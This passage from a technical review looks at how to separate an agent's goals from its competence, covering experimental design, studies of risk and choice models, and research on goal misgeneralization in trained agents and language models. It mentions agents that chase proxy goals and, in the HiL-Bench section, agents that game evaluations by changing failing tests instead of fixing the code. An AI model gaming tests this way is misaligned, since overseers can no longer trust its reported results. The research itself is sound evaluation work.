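The split test places the coins at different distances, and the side-by-side test places both nearby. At β = 2, the side-by-side test has a discrimination value of 0.60 nats at any planning depth of 2 or more. The split test has the same value at depths of 8 or more, but a value of zero at depths from 2 to 7. An observer who takes the shorter depths into account therefore has good reason to run side-by-side tests. Each of the four approaches goes wrong when its calculation omits the shorter depths.

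An observer who assumes a planning depth of 10 rates the two tests equally, and may well pick the split test because the game already contains levels like it. As with the far tests, assuming the wrong depth does harm only if the assumed and true depths are on opposite sides of 8.

If the observer averages over a prior on planning depth, any weight on depths from 2 to 7 breaks the tie in favour of the side-by-side test. Those depths need more weight to prevent split tests that the observer has already run from strongly favouring the wrong goal. If the observer gives them a probability m under either goal, and knows that β is 2, the odds for goal B can rise as high as 1/m. A prior that gives them less than 5% can therefore let the odds for the wrong goal exceed 20 to 1, even though it would have led the observer to choose the right tests.

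Under a worst-case design, the observer avoids split tests if the lowest planning depth in the range is 7 or less and faces the same tie if it is 8, with no intermediate option.

The fourth approach, which spends part of the budget on measuring competence, fails when too little of that part goes to planning depth. The precision term in the DT criterion covers β and the lapse rate but not depth, because it uses Fisher information, which is defined only for parameters that vary smoothly, and depth is a whole number. The observer therefore has to add separate tests of depth. One such test offers a choice between an empty route and a route with a small coin eight steps away. Both goals favour the coin by 1, so a program that plans far enough to see the coin takes it 88% of the time, and one that doesn't chooses at random. It takes about seven of these tests to distinguish a depth of 10 from a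 depth of 3 by 3 nats. With only two tests, a short-sighted program takes the coin both times in a quarter of experiments, and the result then favours a depth of 10 over 3 by 3 to 1.

| Approach | Condition for error | Evidence for the wrong goal after ten split tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal value | Assumed depth is 8 or more | 33 nats |
| Averaging over a prior | Depths 2 to 7 have no weight, or too little | 33 nats with no weight, 3 nats with 5% |
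| Worst case | Range of depths starts at 8 or higher | 33 nats |
| Discrimination plus estimation | Tests measure β but hardly measure depth | 11 nats with 20 agreement tests, up to 33 with more |

The first three rows assume that the observer uses the same depths to analyse the results as to choose the tests, and knows β.

### A goal missing from the list

The opposite error is to take a difference in goals for a lack of competence. It happens when the agent's real goal is not among the hypotheses.

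The program tested on the first pair of goals, the coin and the end of the level, might want neither and instead prefer the shorter route, by a gap of 1 and with a β of 2. In twenty conflict tests, the coin happens to be nearer in ten and the exit in the other ten. The program takes the shorter route 18 times, but it fetches the coin in ten tests and leaves it in ten, so the best-fitting β is zero under either goal. The observer concludes that the program is incompetent, although it pursued its own goal quite well.

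The mistake is harder to notice if the coin is nearer in most of the tests. When the coin is nearer in 80% of them, the program fetches it 73% of the time, as a program with goal A and the usual default β of 1 would.

Agreement tests can check whether the list contains the true goal and the model of competence is right. If both hold, the same β should fit the agreement tests and the conflict tests. Suppose the program takes the safe path in 18 of 20 agreement tests where every goal, including its own, favours that path by 1. The agreement tests then give a β of 2.2, while the conflict tests gave zero. A single β fitted to all forty tests is 0.85, and it fits worse than two separate values by 4.1 nats. If β were the same in both kinds of test, a difference this large would occur in about 0.4% of experiments. Goals A and B both fail this check, so the observer should look for a third goal.

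A mismatch can also arise because the program is less competent in the conflict tests, as with the corridors and the moving platforms. The observer can reduce this risk by building both kinds of test from the same distances and obstacles. Repeating conflict tests also helps and doesn't require a list of goals. A random chooser makes the same choice twice in a row half the time, whereas a program with β = 2 and a gap of 1 does so 79% of the time, whichever option its goal favors. If an agent's choices are consistent with each other but not with any listed goal, it probably has an unlisted goal, or at least an unlisted habit.

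A goal can be wrong even if its fitted β is the same on different sets of tests. In the two-coin example, the false goal B has a β of 2.2 on both the split tests and the agreement tests. Goal A, the right one, fails the check if the observer wrongly assumes a depth of 10, since its β is then zero on one set and 2.2 on the other. The check tests a goal together with a model of competence, so the wrong depth can make the right goal fail. Goal B fails only once the observer adds side-by-side tests, where its fitted β drops to zero.

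### Noise that looks like a preference

The same confusion arises on a large scale in interpreting people's choices between gambles. Economists describe a person's attitude to risk by the shape of a utility function, so they treat it as part of what the person wants. Several experiments had found that people who score lower on cognitive tests are more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people were choosing more randomly, and that the tasks made this randomness look like caution.

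Andersson and colleagues tested this by changing the task and seeing whether the correlation changed sign, a design they set out in a 2013 working paper. Statistics Denmark invited a random sample of Danish adults to take part online, and about 11% did. Each person worked down a list of ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, both with two equally likely prizes. The safer lottery stayed the same and the riskier one improved from row to row, so a consistent person starts with the safer option and switches at some point. The number of safe choices measures risk aversion. A year later, many of the same people did a second list with different prizes.

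| | List 1 (2008) | List 2 (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery, Danish crowns | 30 or 50 | 25 or 45 |
| Riskier lottery, first row | 5 or 60 | 5 or 40 |
| Riskier lottery, last row | 5 or 220 | 5 or 215 |
| Safe choices by a risk-neutral person who never errs | 2 | 5 |
| Safe choices by a mildly risk-averse person who never errs | 3 | 6 |
| Safe choices by a random chooser, on average | 5 | 5 |
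| People analysed | 1,756 | 1,142 |
| Correlation of test score with safe choices | −0.073 | +0.114 |

The mildly risk-averse person in the table has the average degree of risk aversion that Andersson and colleagues estimated. Errors pull anyone's number of safe choices towards five, which makes this person look more cautious on list 1 and less cautious on list 2. The cognitive test was the same for both lists and gave people ten minutes to complete up to twenty patterns of symbols. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices on list 1 and more on list 2, and both correlations were statistically significant. Among the 905 people whose answers were usable on both lists, the correlations were −0.120 and +0.084, so a change in who took part does not explain the reversal.

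A score one standard deviation higher went with about 0.14 fewer safe choices on list 1 and up to 0.2 more on list 2. These effects are small, but they matter because an economist who used only list 1 would have reported that less able people dislike risk more, and would have reported the opposite using only list 2.

Andersson and colleagues then fitted a model with a separate term for noise to both lists together. It gives the probability of choosing the safer lottery as

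P(safe) = Φ(difference in expected utility / (τ × μ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ adjusts for the size of the prizes, and τ measures noise, so that 1/τ plays roughly the part of β. The utility function has one parameter, γ, which is zero for a risk-neutral person and rises with risk aversion. When the model gave everyone the same τ, each extra point on the cognitive test lowered γ by 0.008, an effect significant only at the 10% level. When τ could vary with the test score and other traits, the effect on γ fell to 0.004, with a standard error equally large, while each point lowered τ by 0.009, with a standard error of 0.001. Pooling two lists with opposite biases had therefore not been enough by itself. The analysis also had to let competence differ between people.

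The estimate of 0.004 does not rule out a small real link between ability and risk aversion. But the method does not remove every link. Two personality traits, agreeableness and openness, had nearly the same relation to risk aversion whether or not the model let noise vary. Noise can hide a real difference in preferences as well as create a false one. Older people made noisier choices, and they appeared slightly less averse to risk only after the model allowed for this.

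Later reviews broadly agree. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion*, a meta-analysis from 2019, attributes the reversal to the share of answers that count as risk-averse, which was 80% on the first list and 50% on the second. It found a small negative correlation between ability and risk aversion when people chose among gains, and none when losses were involved. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, compared the two explanations directly, using 62 correlations from 30 studies, and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion after accounting for the direction in which random choices would bias each task. *Cognitive abilities and risk-taking* adds that noise can make abler people look both less averse to risk and more averse to losses, so a difference in competence can be mistaken for two differences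 in preference.

### Same tastes, different scale

Andersson and colleagues could compare two tasks with known and opposite biases, but researchers who study how people choose products, routes or public policies often have only one task and two groups of people. They want to know whether the groups differ in what they want (taste) or only in how consistently they choose (scale, which corresponds to β).

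Swait and Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993. In the geometry of goal and rationality described earlier, two groups with the same tastes and different scales have weight vectors that point the same way but differ in length. The test has two stages:

1. Fit each group separately, then fit both together with one shared direction and a free ratio of lengths. If the shared direction fits much worse, the groups differ in taste.
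2. If it does not, fit both together with the same length as well. If that fits much worse, the groups differ in scale.

In each stage, twice the drop in log-likelihood follows a chi-square distribution when the simpler model is true. In the first stage, the number of degrees of freedom is one less than the number of features.

Researchers often don't control for scale. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation* cites a review in which most published studies of health preferences had compared groups without doing so. But controlling for scale brings another risk, because a group can pass the first stage without sharing any tastes.

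Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, show this with a survey of 318 people who chose among packages for offsetting damage to marine wildlife. They compared 68 people who seemed to have answered at random with the other 250. A model with identical weights for both groups fitted far worse than separate models. When the scale of the weights could differ between the groups, however, the test did not reject shared tastes (p = 0.08). The fitted scale for the random group was about 0.00000002 of the other group's. Weights that close to zero predict almost random choices whatever the tastes, so the random group's answers are compatible with any tastes. The result resembles the missing-goal error, in which a β of zero makes a goal on the list fit an agent that does not have it.

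The scale in Davis and colleagues' first example is conspicuously small. Their second example is more worrying because the estimates look normal. They simulated two groups of 5,000 people, with each person making one choice among three options with four features. The first group cared about all four features, and the second about only the last two. The test did not reject shared tastes (p = 0.9995), and the relative scale was 0.32.

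| Feature | Group 1, fitted weight | Group 1's weight × 0.32 | Group 2, fitted weight | Does group 2 care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | no |
| 2 | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.04 | no |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.14 | yes |
| 4 | −0.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 | yes |

The second group's choices were so noisy that 5,000 of them were not enough to distinguish a weight of 0.04 from zero. An analyst would report that the groups want the same things and that the second is less consistent. In the platform game, this would be like describing a program that ignores coins as one that seeks them but plays badly. Failing to reject the hypothesis that the groups share the same tastes is only weak evidence that they do, unless the test had enough data to detect a difference.

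A survey of 52 members of fishing organisations in Chile shows how a good result for a whole sample can hide a weak one for most respondents. Respondents marked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring their fishing areas. The two kinds of answer passed the test for shared tastes (p = 0.27), with the "least important" answers noisier. Davis and colleagues then fitted a model that allowed groups of respondents to have different scales, and found that only a quarter of respondents discriminated clearly among the reasons. For the other three quarters, the "least important" answers were indistinguishable from random choices, and the "most important" answers showed only that one reason was unpopular.

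Davis and colleagues recommend that researchers report each group's weights, with their uncertainty, at that group's own scale. How precisely the data determine the scale matters more than how small it is. In two simulated data sets, the noisier group's scale was about a fifth of the other group's. In the first data set, where the data determined the scale a little better, all four features were significant for the noisier group, but in the second none were.

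### When every person has a different scale

The test by Swait and Louviere compares groups that the researcher can identify in advance. In the 2000s some researchers tried to estimate how scale and taste vary at random from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* does this by multiplying each person's weights by a random scale, and compares the result with simpler models on ten data sets.

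Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these models cannot separate differences in scale from differences in taste, because choices depend only on the product of scale and taste. They illustrate this with data on 2,197 people in Denmark who chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost, fitting three models in which the product has the same family of distributions.

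| Model | Log-likelihood | Estimated spread of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes for time and cost may be correlated, no separate scale | −9,326.7 | – |
| Tastes uncorrelated, separate random scale | −9,326.5 | 1.86 |
| Tastes may be correlated, separate random scale | −9,323.9 | 0.12, indistinguishable from zero |

The models fit about equally well, and Hess and Rose attribute the remaining differences to simulation error. An analyst who fitted only the second model would conclude that people differ enormously in how consistently they choose, while one who fitted only the third would conclude that they do not differ at all. When Hess and Rose used normal distributions for the tastes, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood by about 300. They argue that this improvement may only reflect a more flexible distribution, so it is not evidence about scale.

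Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that weights can be correlated because of scale or because of taste. People with a high β have large weights on every feature, so differences in scale make the weights rise and fall together. Taste can have the same effect, as when buyers of efficient appliances who respond strongly to a rebate also tend to respond strongly to cheap credit. A model that allows only scale as a source of correlation attributes all of it to scale. An observer who fits a model with random β to many agents may therefore mistake shared goals for shared competence.

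Hess and Rose exempt models that tie scale to something measured, such as the group a person belongs to, but warn that unmodelled differences in taste can still affect the scale estimate. Such models need at least one feature that both groups value equally, for the same reason that goal inference needs agreement tests. *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, a comparison of Scotland and Sweden, allowed every preference to differ between the countries except the one for the purpose of the research. Without that restriction, the model could not have identified the difference in scale.

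The researchers selected this common feature because its weight did not differ significantly between the countries in a model that assumed equal scales. But if the scales did differ, equal weights in that model would mean that people in the two countries valued the feature differently. An observer can make the same mistake by choosing situations in which two agents behave alike as agreement tests, because a clumsy agent that badly wants the coin and a competent one that mildly wants it may fetch it equally often. It is safer to choose agreement tests from what the goal hypotheses imply, before looking at any behaviour.

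## How studies of AI agents separate competence from goals

Experimenters who train an agent have an advantage over an observer who sees only the finished agent, because they know which goal they rewarded and can often guess which other goal would have earned the same reward in training. They can therefore build agreement tests and conflict tests from these goals before they see any behaviour. Most choose the tests by hand instead of computing a design, but they often deal with competence in ways that resemble one of the four approaches.

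### Levels where the goals agree and levels where they differ

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in the game CoinRun on levels where the coin always lay against the right-hand wall, then moved the coin to random reachable places. To tell whether the agent missed the moved coin because of a wrong goal or poor play, they measured two failure rates. On levels like those in training (agreement tests), they counted how often the agent died or got stuck. On levels with a moved coin (conflict tests), they counted how often it missed the coin but still reached the end.

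An agent that ignored coins would still hit some by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The real agent hit the coin more often than that, even when the coin had never moved in training. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably.

An agent that reaches the end of a level in a conflict test shows some skill, but it may still lack the skill to fetch a coin from a ledge on the way. An agent that tried for the coin and fell short would often carry on to the exit, as in the earlier example of the failed jump, and the two failure rates cannot rule this out. Langosco and colleagues also tested the critic, a second network used in their training method to predict future reward. They gave it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The predicted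 reward was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is evidence against an agent that wanted the coin and jumped badly, but not against one that failed to recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place, which Langosco and colleagues also treat as a case of the wrong goal.

The researchers then considered a third goal, reaching the wall at the right-hand end. In ordinary levels, an agent heading for the wall can't be distinguished from one heading right, so they made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time. Clumsiness can't explain this result if the agent was seeking the wall, since even a clumsy agent would have stopped there at least sometimes.

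In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Langosco and colleagues did not fit a choice model, but their figures are enough to fit one. If the runs were independent, they provide about 35 nats of evidence against the hypothesis that the agent wanted lines, even with β set to zero, the value most favourable to that hypothesis.

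Langosco and colleagues also formally define what it means for an agent to have the wrong goal, by comparing two explanations of a run. In one, the policy pursues some reward, and the probability of the run is averaged over a prior on possible rewards. In the other, the policy is a "device" without a goal, and the probability is averaged over a prior on such policies. An agent has the wrong goal if it earns little of the intended reward but the goal-based explanation still fits better.

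Langosco and colleagues computed both averages in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that kept returning to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, as did one that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. This method averages over goals rather than competence, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes competence in its definition, under which an agent pursues the wrong goal in a new setting only if it is robustly capable there.

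Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, sort levels in a similar way. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls well short on the true goal. These are agreement tests and conflict tests for a perfect player, but they may not be for a short-sighted one, because a level counts as distinguishing even if the conflict is too far ahead for the agent to see. The definition assumes perfect play, whatever the agent's actual skill.

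Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents to move a mouse through grid mazes in three games. In the first, the true goal was a piece of cheese and the proxy was the top-left corner, where the cheese usually lay. In the second, the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the third, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and the proxy was collecting keys. Between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels distinguished the true goal from the proxy. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture, agents followed the proxy until the share of these levels reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game.

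Two checks ruled out simple incompetence. The agents scored well on non-distinguishing levels, and on distinguishing levels they scored well by the proxy goal. An agent that had got lost in the new mazes would have reached neither the cheese nor the corner. The proxy score is therefore stronger evidence of competence than a test on other levels, but finding a corner that never moves may be easier than finding cheese whose position varies. Because some levels had no solution, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents only on distinguishing levels to see what score was attainable. Those agents show that the network can learn to find the cheese, but not that the agent that ran to the corner had learned how.

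The remedy in the paper's title is a training method that picks the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best attainable score, is largest. In the corner game, agents trained with every version of the method found the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, which calculated the best attainable score exactly, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

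In the key game, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it used the agent's highest past score on a level as the estimate of the best attainable score. The levels that distinguish between goals in that game have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score on them by luck. As a result, levels the agent could have solved appeared to be beyond its ability, and a difference in goals appeared to be a limit on competence.

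### Measuring ability on parts of a task

Language models need a different approach, because an experimenter usually gives them the goal in a prompt and wants to know how far they pursue it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

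GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Each score is an expected return. A GD of 1 means the model makes full use of its ability, even if that ability is modest, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A value above 1 means the experimenter has misjudged the model's ability.

Everitt and colleagues estimate the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities by splitting larger tasks into subtasks and testing the model on each. All the tasks use blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time.

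| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Name the two towers closest in height, given the block heights | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Build those towers, despite random errors and distracting text | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
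| Combined | Build them without being told the heights | All five |

For Information Gathering, researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. A simulation then takes the blocks from a real run of the full task, adds a recorded error to each true height, and builds a tower from the two blocks that now seem tallest. The tower's true height is the score the model would get if it fully used its ability. The random score is the height of a tower built from two blocks picked at random. The simulation repeats this 10,000 times.

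With three blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average, and the best pair averages 16.25 cm. Suppose a simulation based on the model's measuring errors in the subtask predicts towers of 16.1 cm, but the model actually builds towers of 15.7 cm. Its goal-directedness (GD) is its actual gain over a random pair divided by the predicted gain, which is 0.7 / 1.1, or 0.64. If the model had been just as careless in the subtask, the simulation would have predicted 15.7 cm, and its GD would have been 1.

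Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and 30 random seeds for each task and subtask. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they also seemed to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though the gap was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built a poor tower without taking them.

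Goal-directedness did not simply follow performance. No model solved Plan and Execute perfectly, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high goal-directedness on it because they did the building step as well within the larger task as on its own. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when that was the whole task but did no better than the others in the larger one, so their goal-directedness was lower. The ranking of the models was roughly the same across all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer context of the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on Information Gathering helped, but its score was still far below the one its abilities predicted.

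This method resembles a pilot stage that measures competence before the main experiment. It does without β, and it needs abilities to carry over from the subtasks to the whole. Everitt and colleagues state several assumptions:

- The model must understand how the subtasks fit together, or poor planning will look like a lack of effort. The logs showed that models nearly always had the right idea, but in three of the four tasks some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.
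- Goal-directedness on tasks that split into parts must say something about tasks that do not. The stable ranking gives this some support.
- A small subtask must demand less goal-directedness than a large task.
- The score concerns only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the model to give short answers or to finish quickly, and such a goal would compete with careful measuring.

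The weakest assumption is that models make a full effort in small subtasks. Everitt and colleagues defend it by pointing out that, if it were false, the models would have been fully goal-directed or the longer context would have explained the drop. That shows that models slacken more in large tasks, but not that they don't slacken in small ones. The paper also uses the number of measurements in the height subtask as a second measure of goal-directedness, and the models differ on it. A model that stops measuring early therefore gets a low estimate of its ability, which raises its measured goal-directedness on the larger task.

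The last assumption limits what we can conclude from a low score. A model that measures each block once may be careless, or it may be competently trying to finish quickly, which is the missing-goal problem again. Everitt and colleagues also dropped runs that had not finished after roughly a hundred steps, which excluded some of the clumsiest behaviour. They left out reasoning models too, which often invented the environment's replies. All eight models tested have long been superseded, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurements on newer ones.

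### Holding difficulty fixed and reading the agent's map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, identify capability as a confounder of behavioural tests. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in a text version of a grid. They let it see the whole grid because language-model agents that saw only part of it backtracked so much that it was hard to tell whether they lacked ability or goal-directedness.

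One study compared each of an agent's moves with those of an optimal player, on grids from 7 to 15 squares wide and from fully open to maze-like. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids grew larger or denser, as it would for an agent with the right goal and limited skill. The study then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes preserve the size, the density and the length of the shortest route, and none of them significantly changed the agent's performance. An observer can use pairs of original and transformed grids to keep competence the same while changing something else.

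Arghal and colleagues also looked for a competing goal by adding a key. When the key opened a door on the way, the agent fetched it and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led towards the key.

In the most informative version, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. An agent that cared only about reaching the goal would take each route about half the time, but this agent picked up the key in 67% of runs. Over about a hundred independent runs, that would give roughly 6 nats of evidence against indifference between the routes. A habit of taking one side could produce the same figure, so Arghal and colleagues also ran the agent on an identical grid without the key. Its routes on the two grids overlapped by only 66% on average. The agent reached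 the goal in 71% of runs with the key and 76% without it.

In their second method, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activations what each square of the grid contained. The decoded map was right for about 70% of squares. It showed roughly where the agent and the goal were, but little detail about the walls. They then checked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one.

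A wrong map limits competence, so this result suggests that many errors came from poor information rather than a lack of interest in the goal. But some of the matches must be accidental. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so a random wrong move will often suit a wrong map. The decoded map also predicted the agent's moves less well overall, with 82.5% of moves optimal on it compared with about 87% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to name one location each for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid, though this also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

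They could not yet show that the map causes the behaviour. The agent's choices changed only when they altered the activations in all the layers at once.

### Fitting β separately for each goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, do use a β. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts an agent's behaviour than random choice does. For a single choice it is

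MEG(goal) = maximum over β of the average of [ln P(choice | goal, β) − ln(1 / number of options)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The Boltzmann rule fits the mouse's behaviour best at β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, where it also predicts 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for choosing at random, so the MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always finds the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

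Fitting β for each goal keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would make the mouse that always finds the cheese look more goal-directed, because the average log-probability of its choices would rise from −0.13 to −0.018.

The discrimination value T treats the rival's β in the same way. For single choices by an agent that follows the Boltzmann rule, T is the MEG of the true goal minus the MEG of the rival. In the 71/29 design, the true agent has an MEG of 0.429 nats per test for goal A and 0.016 for goal B, so T is the 0.413 nats found earlier.

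This holds as long as the best β for the rival goal is positive. But MEG also allows negative values, so a mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. On conflict tests alone, goals A and B would both score 0.33, the same problem that a negative β_B caused earlier. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a simple correction is to make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance on the goal.

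"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) on a windy grid with a goal in one corner and a cliff along the top. As the share of steps on which agents acted at random rose from 10% to 90%, their MEG fell steadily towards zero. MEG therefore cannot distinguish a weak goal from frequent random lapses. A second experiment widened the goal from one square to four along the top row and the last column, and calculated optimal behaviour each time. The MEG of the true goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. The highest MEG over all the utility functions considered stayed high, because an optimal agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicts its route more precisely.

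An observer who picked the highest-scoring goal would have chosen one that was too narrow, even though the agent played perfectly. Starting the agent closer to another part of the wide goal would expose the mistake. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score depends on the situations the agent acts in, and that computing it requires running other policies in the same environment.

### Agents that cannot reach the goal

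Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that such measures confuse having a goal with being able to reach it. They change the mouse example in three ways. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to pursue cheese as any other. If a stone replaces the mouse, its behaviour is optimal for a stone that craves cheese, because it cannot move. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so its route does not show whether it wanted to end up there.

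MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that MEG is zero for any outcome the agent cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no behaviour could then score above zero, so a score of zero does not show that the agent lacks the goal. They are right, and MacDermott and colleagues say much the same when they describe MEG as a measure of evidence for a goal, since a lack of evidence does not imply that there is no goal.

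Rajcic and Søgaard also grant that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory deal with these cases, because it compares an agent's score with the best score that agent could achieve. But the stone's best score equals its random score, so its GD is zero divided by zero. The same happens with the missing cheese and the black hole. An undefined score is reasonable here, since no behaviour in those situations could settle the question.

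An experimenter can fix two of the three cases by changing the test, putting cheese in the maze in one and giving the mouse a way to avoid the black hole in the other. The stone is harder because the limit is in the agent itself. A program that never gets past the first ledge poses the same problem, and an observer who wants to know whether its goal is the coin must put the coin before the ledge.

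Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could tell whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or relief from hunger, and they conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. An observer with a short list of goals avoids that question by asking only which goal on the list fits best. No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared. Arghal and colleagues cite it, and the maps they decode from an agent's activations partly answer it by giving an observer some evidence about what the agent was trying to do when it failed. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a network's internals will help in general. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given only the weights could not tell which task a network had learned. Arghal and colleagues use a different kind of evidence, since they read activations during a task.

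### Where no choice model exists

For a language model that writes code or uses a computer, the possible actions are too many and too varied to list, and there is no established choice model with a β. Arghal and colleagues use an optimal player instead, which works because a computer can solve a grid exactly. Everitt and colleagues use subtasks and a simulation. For open-ended work, experimenters often rely on a second language model that reads the record of a run and judges it.

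*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help at the right times. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by type. Tool-use failures include calling the wrong tools, and logic failures include reasoning badly from correct premises. "Alignment" failures include redefining the goal from the outset, inventing missing information, and gaming the evaluation, for instance by changing failing tests instead of fixing the program.

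These categories mix competence and goals. An agent that changes the tests may be unable to fix the program, or it may be able to fix it but satisfied with just passing the tests. Its record could look the same in both cases. An experimenter could tell them apart by giving the agent the same bug with the test files locked. Fixing the program would then be the only way to pass, so a failure would point to a lack of ability. This agreement test doesn't require knowing the agent's rationality parameter, β, but it does require a second run, so a judge can't do it from old records alone.

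### Designs computed for agents

*ATLAS* (2026) describes a way to compute which experiment to run, by evolving candidates to tell simulated learning agents apart. One pair of agents differed in learning rate (0.2 and 0.05). Each experiment was a schedule that fixed, for each trial and option, whether a choice would earn a reward. The researchers started the search from 1,000 different points, and every run settled within 2,000 steps. The best schedules from ten runs had the same basic form, with rewards in blocks and a few exceptions. The learning rates were fixed in advance, so this is a design at nominal values. It separates agents by competence, whereas the problem here is to separate them by goals. The same search could in principle compare agents with different goals.

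*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) comes closest to a maximin design for goals. An observer learns a reward function by watching an expert in a series of mazes. If the maze never changed, the expert would always walk to the nearest of three goal squares, and the observer would never learn about the other two. Kleine Buening et al. therefore choose each new maze by maximin Bayesian regret, where regret is the reward a policy loses compared with someone who knew the true reward function. For each available maze, the observer finds the policy with the lowest average regret over the reward functions that still seem possible. The next maze is the one where this lowest average regret is highest.

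The rule takes its worst case over mazes, not over the expert's competence. Suppose the observer in the running example considers goals A and B equally likely. In a conflict test, any policy loses 0.5 on average because it cannot suit both goals. In an agreement test, the safe path suits both, so the loss is zero and the rule would never choose that test. The rule would also prefer far conflict tests, where the loss is 1, to near ones, although the observer learns nothing about a short-sighted agent from far tests. Kleine Buening and colleagues model the expert with the Boltzmann rule and describe its β as a matter of the observer's judgement, so a wrong judgement would affect both the choice of mazes and the inference.

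Nobody appears to have applied a DT-optimal design, or one that is maximin over competence, to a trained agent. Work that combines discrimination with estimation, such as May and Tommasi's, deals with statistical models of measured responses. The obstacles are modest for a small game-playing agent. An experimenter could list the goals, simulate agents at several planning depths and lapse rates, and compute T for each kind of level. For a language-model agent, the experimenter would first need the missing choice model.
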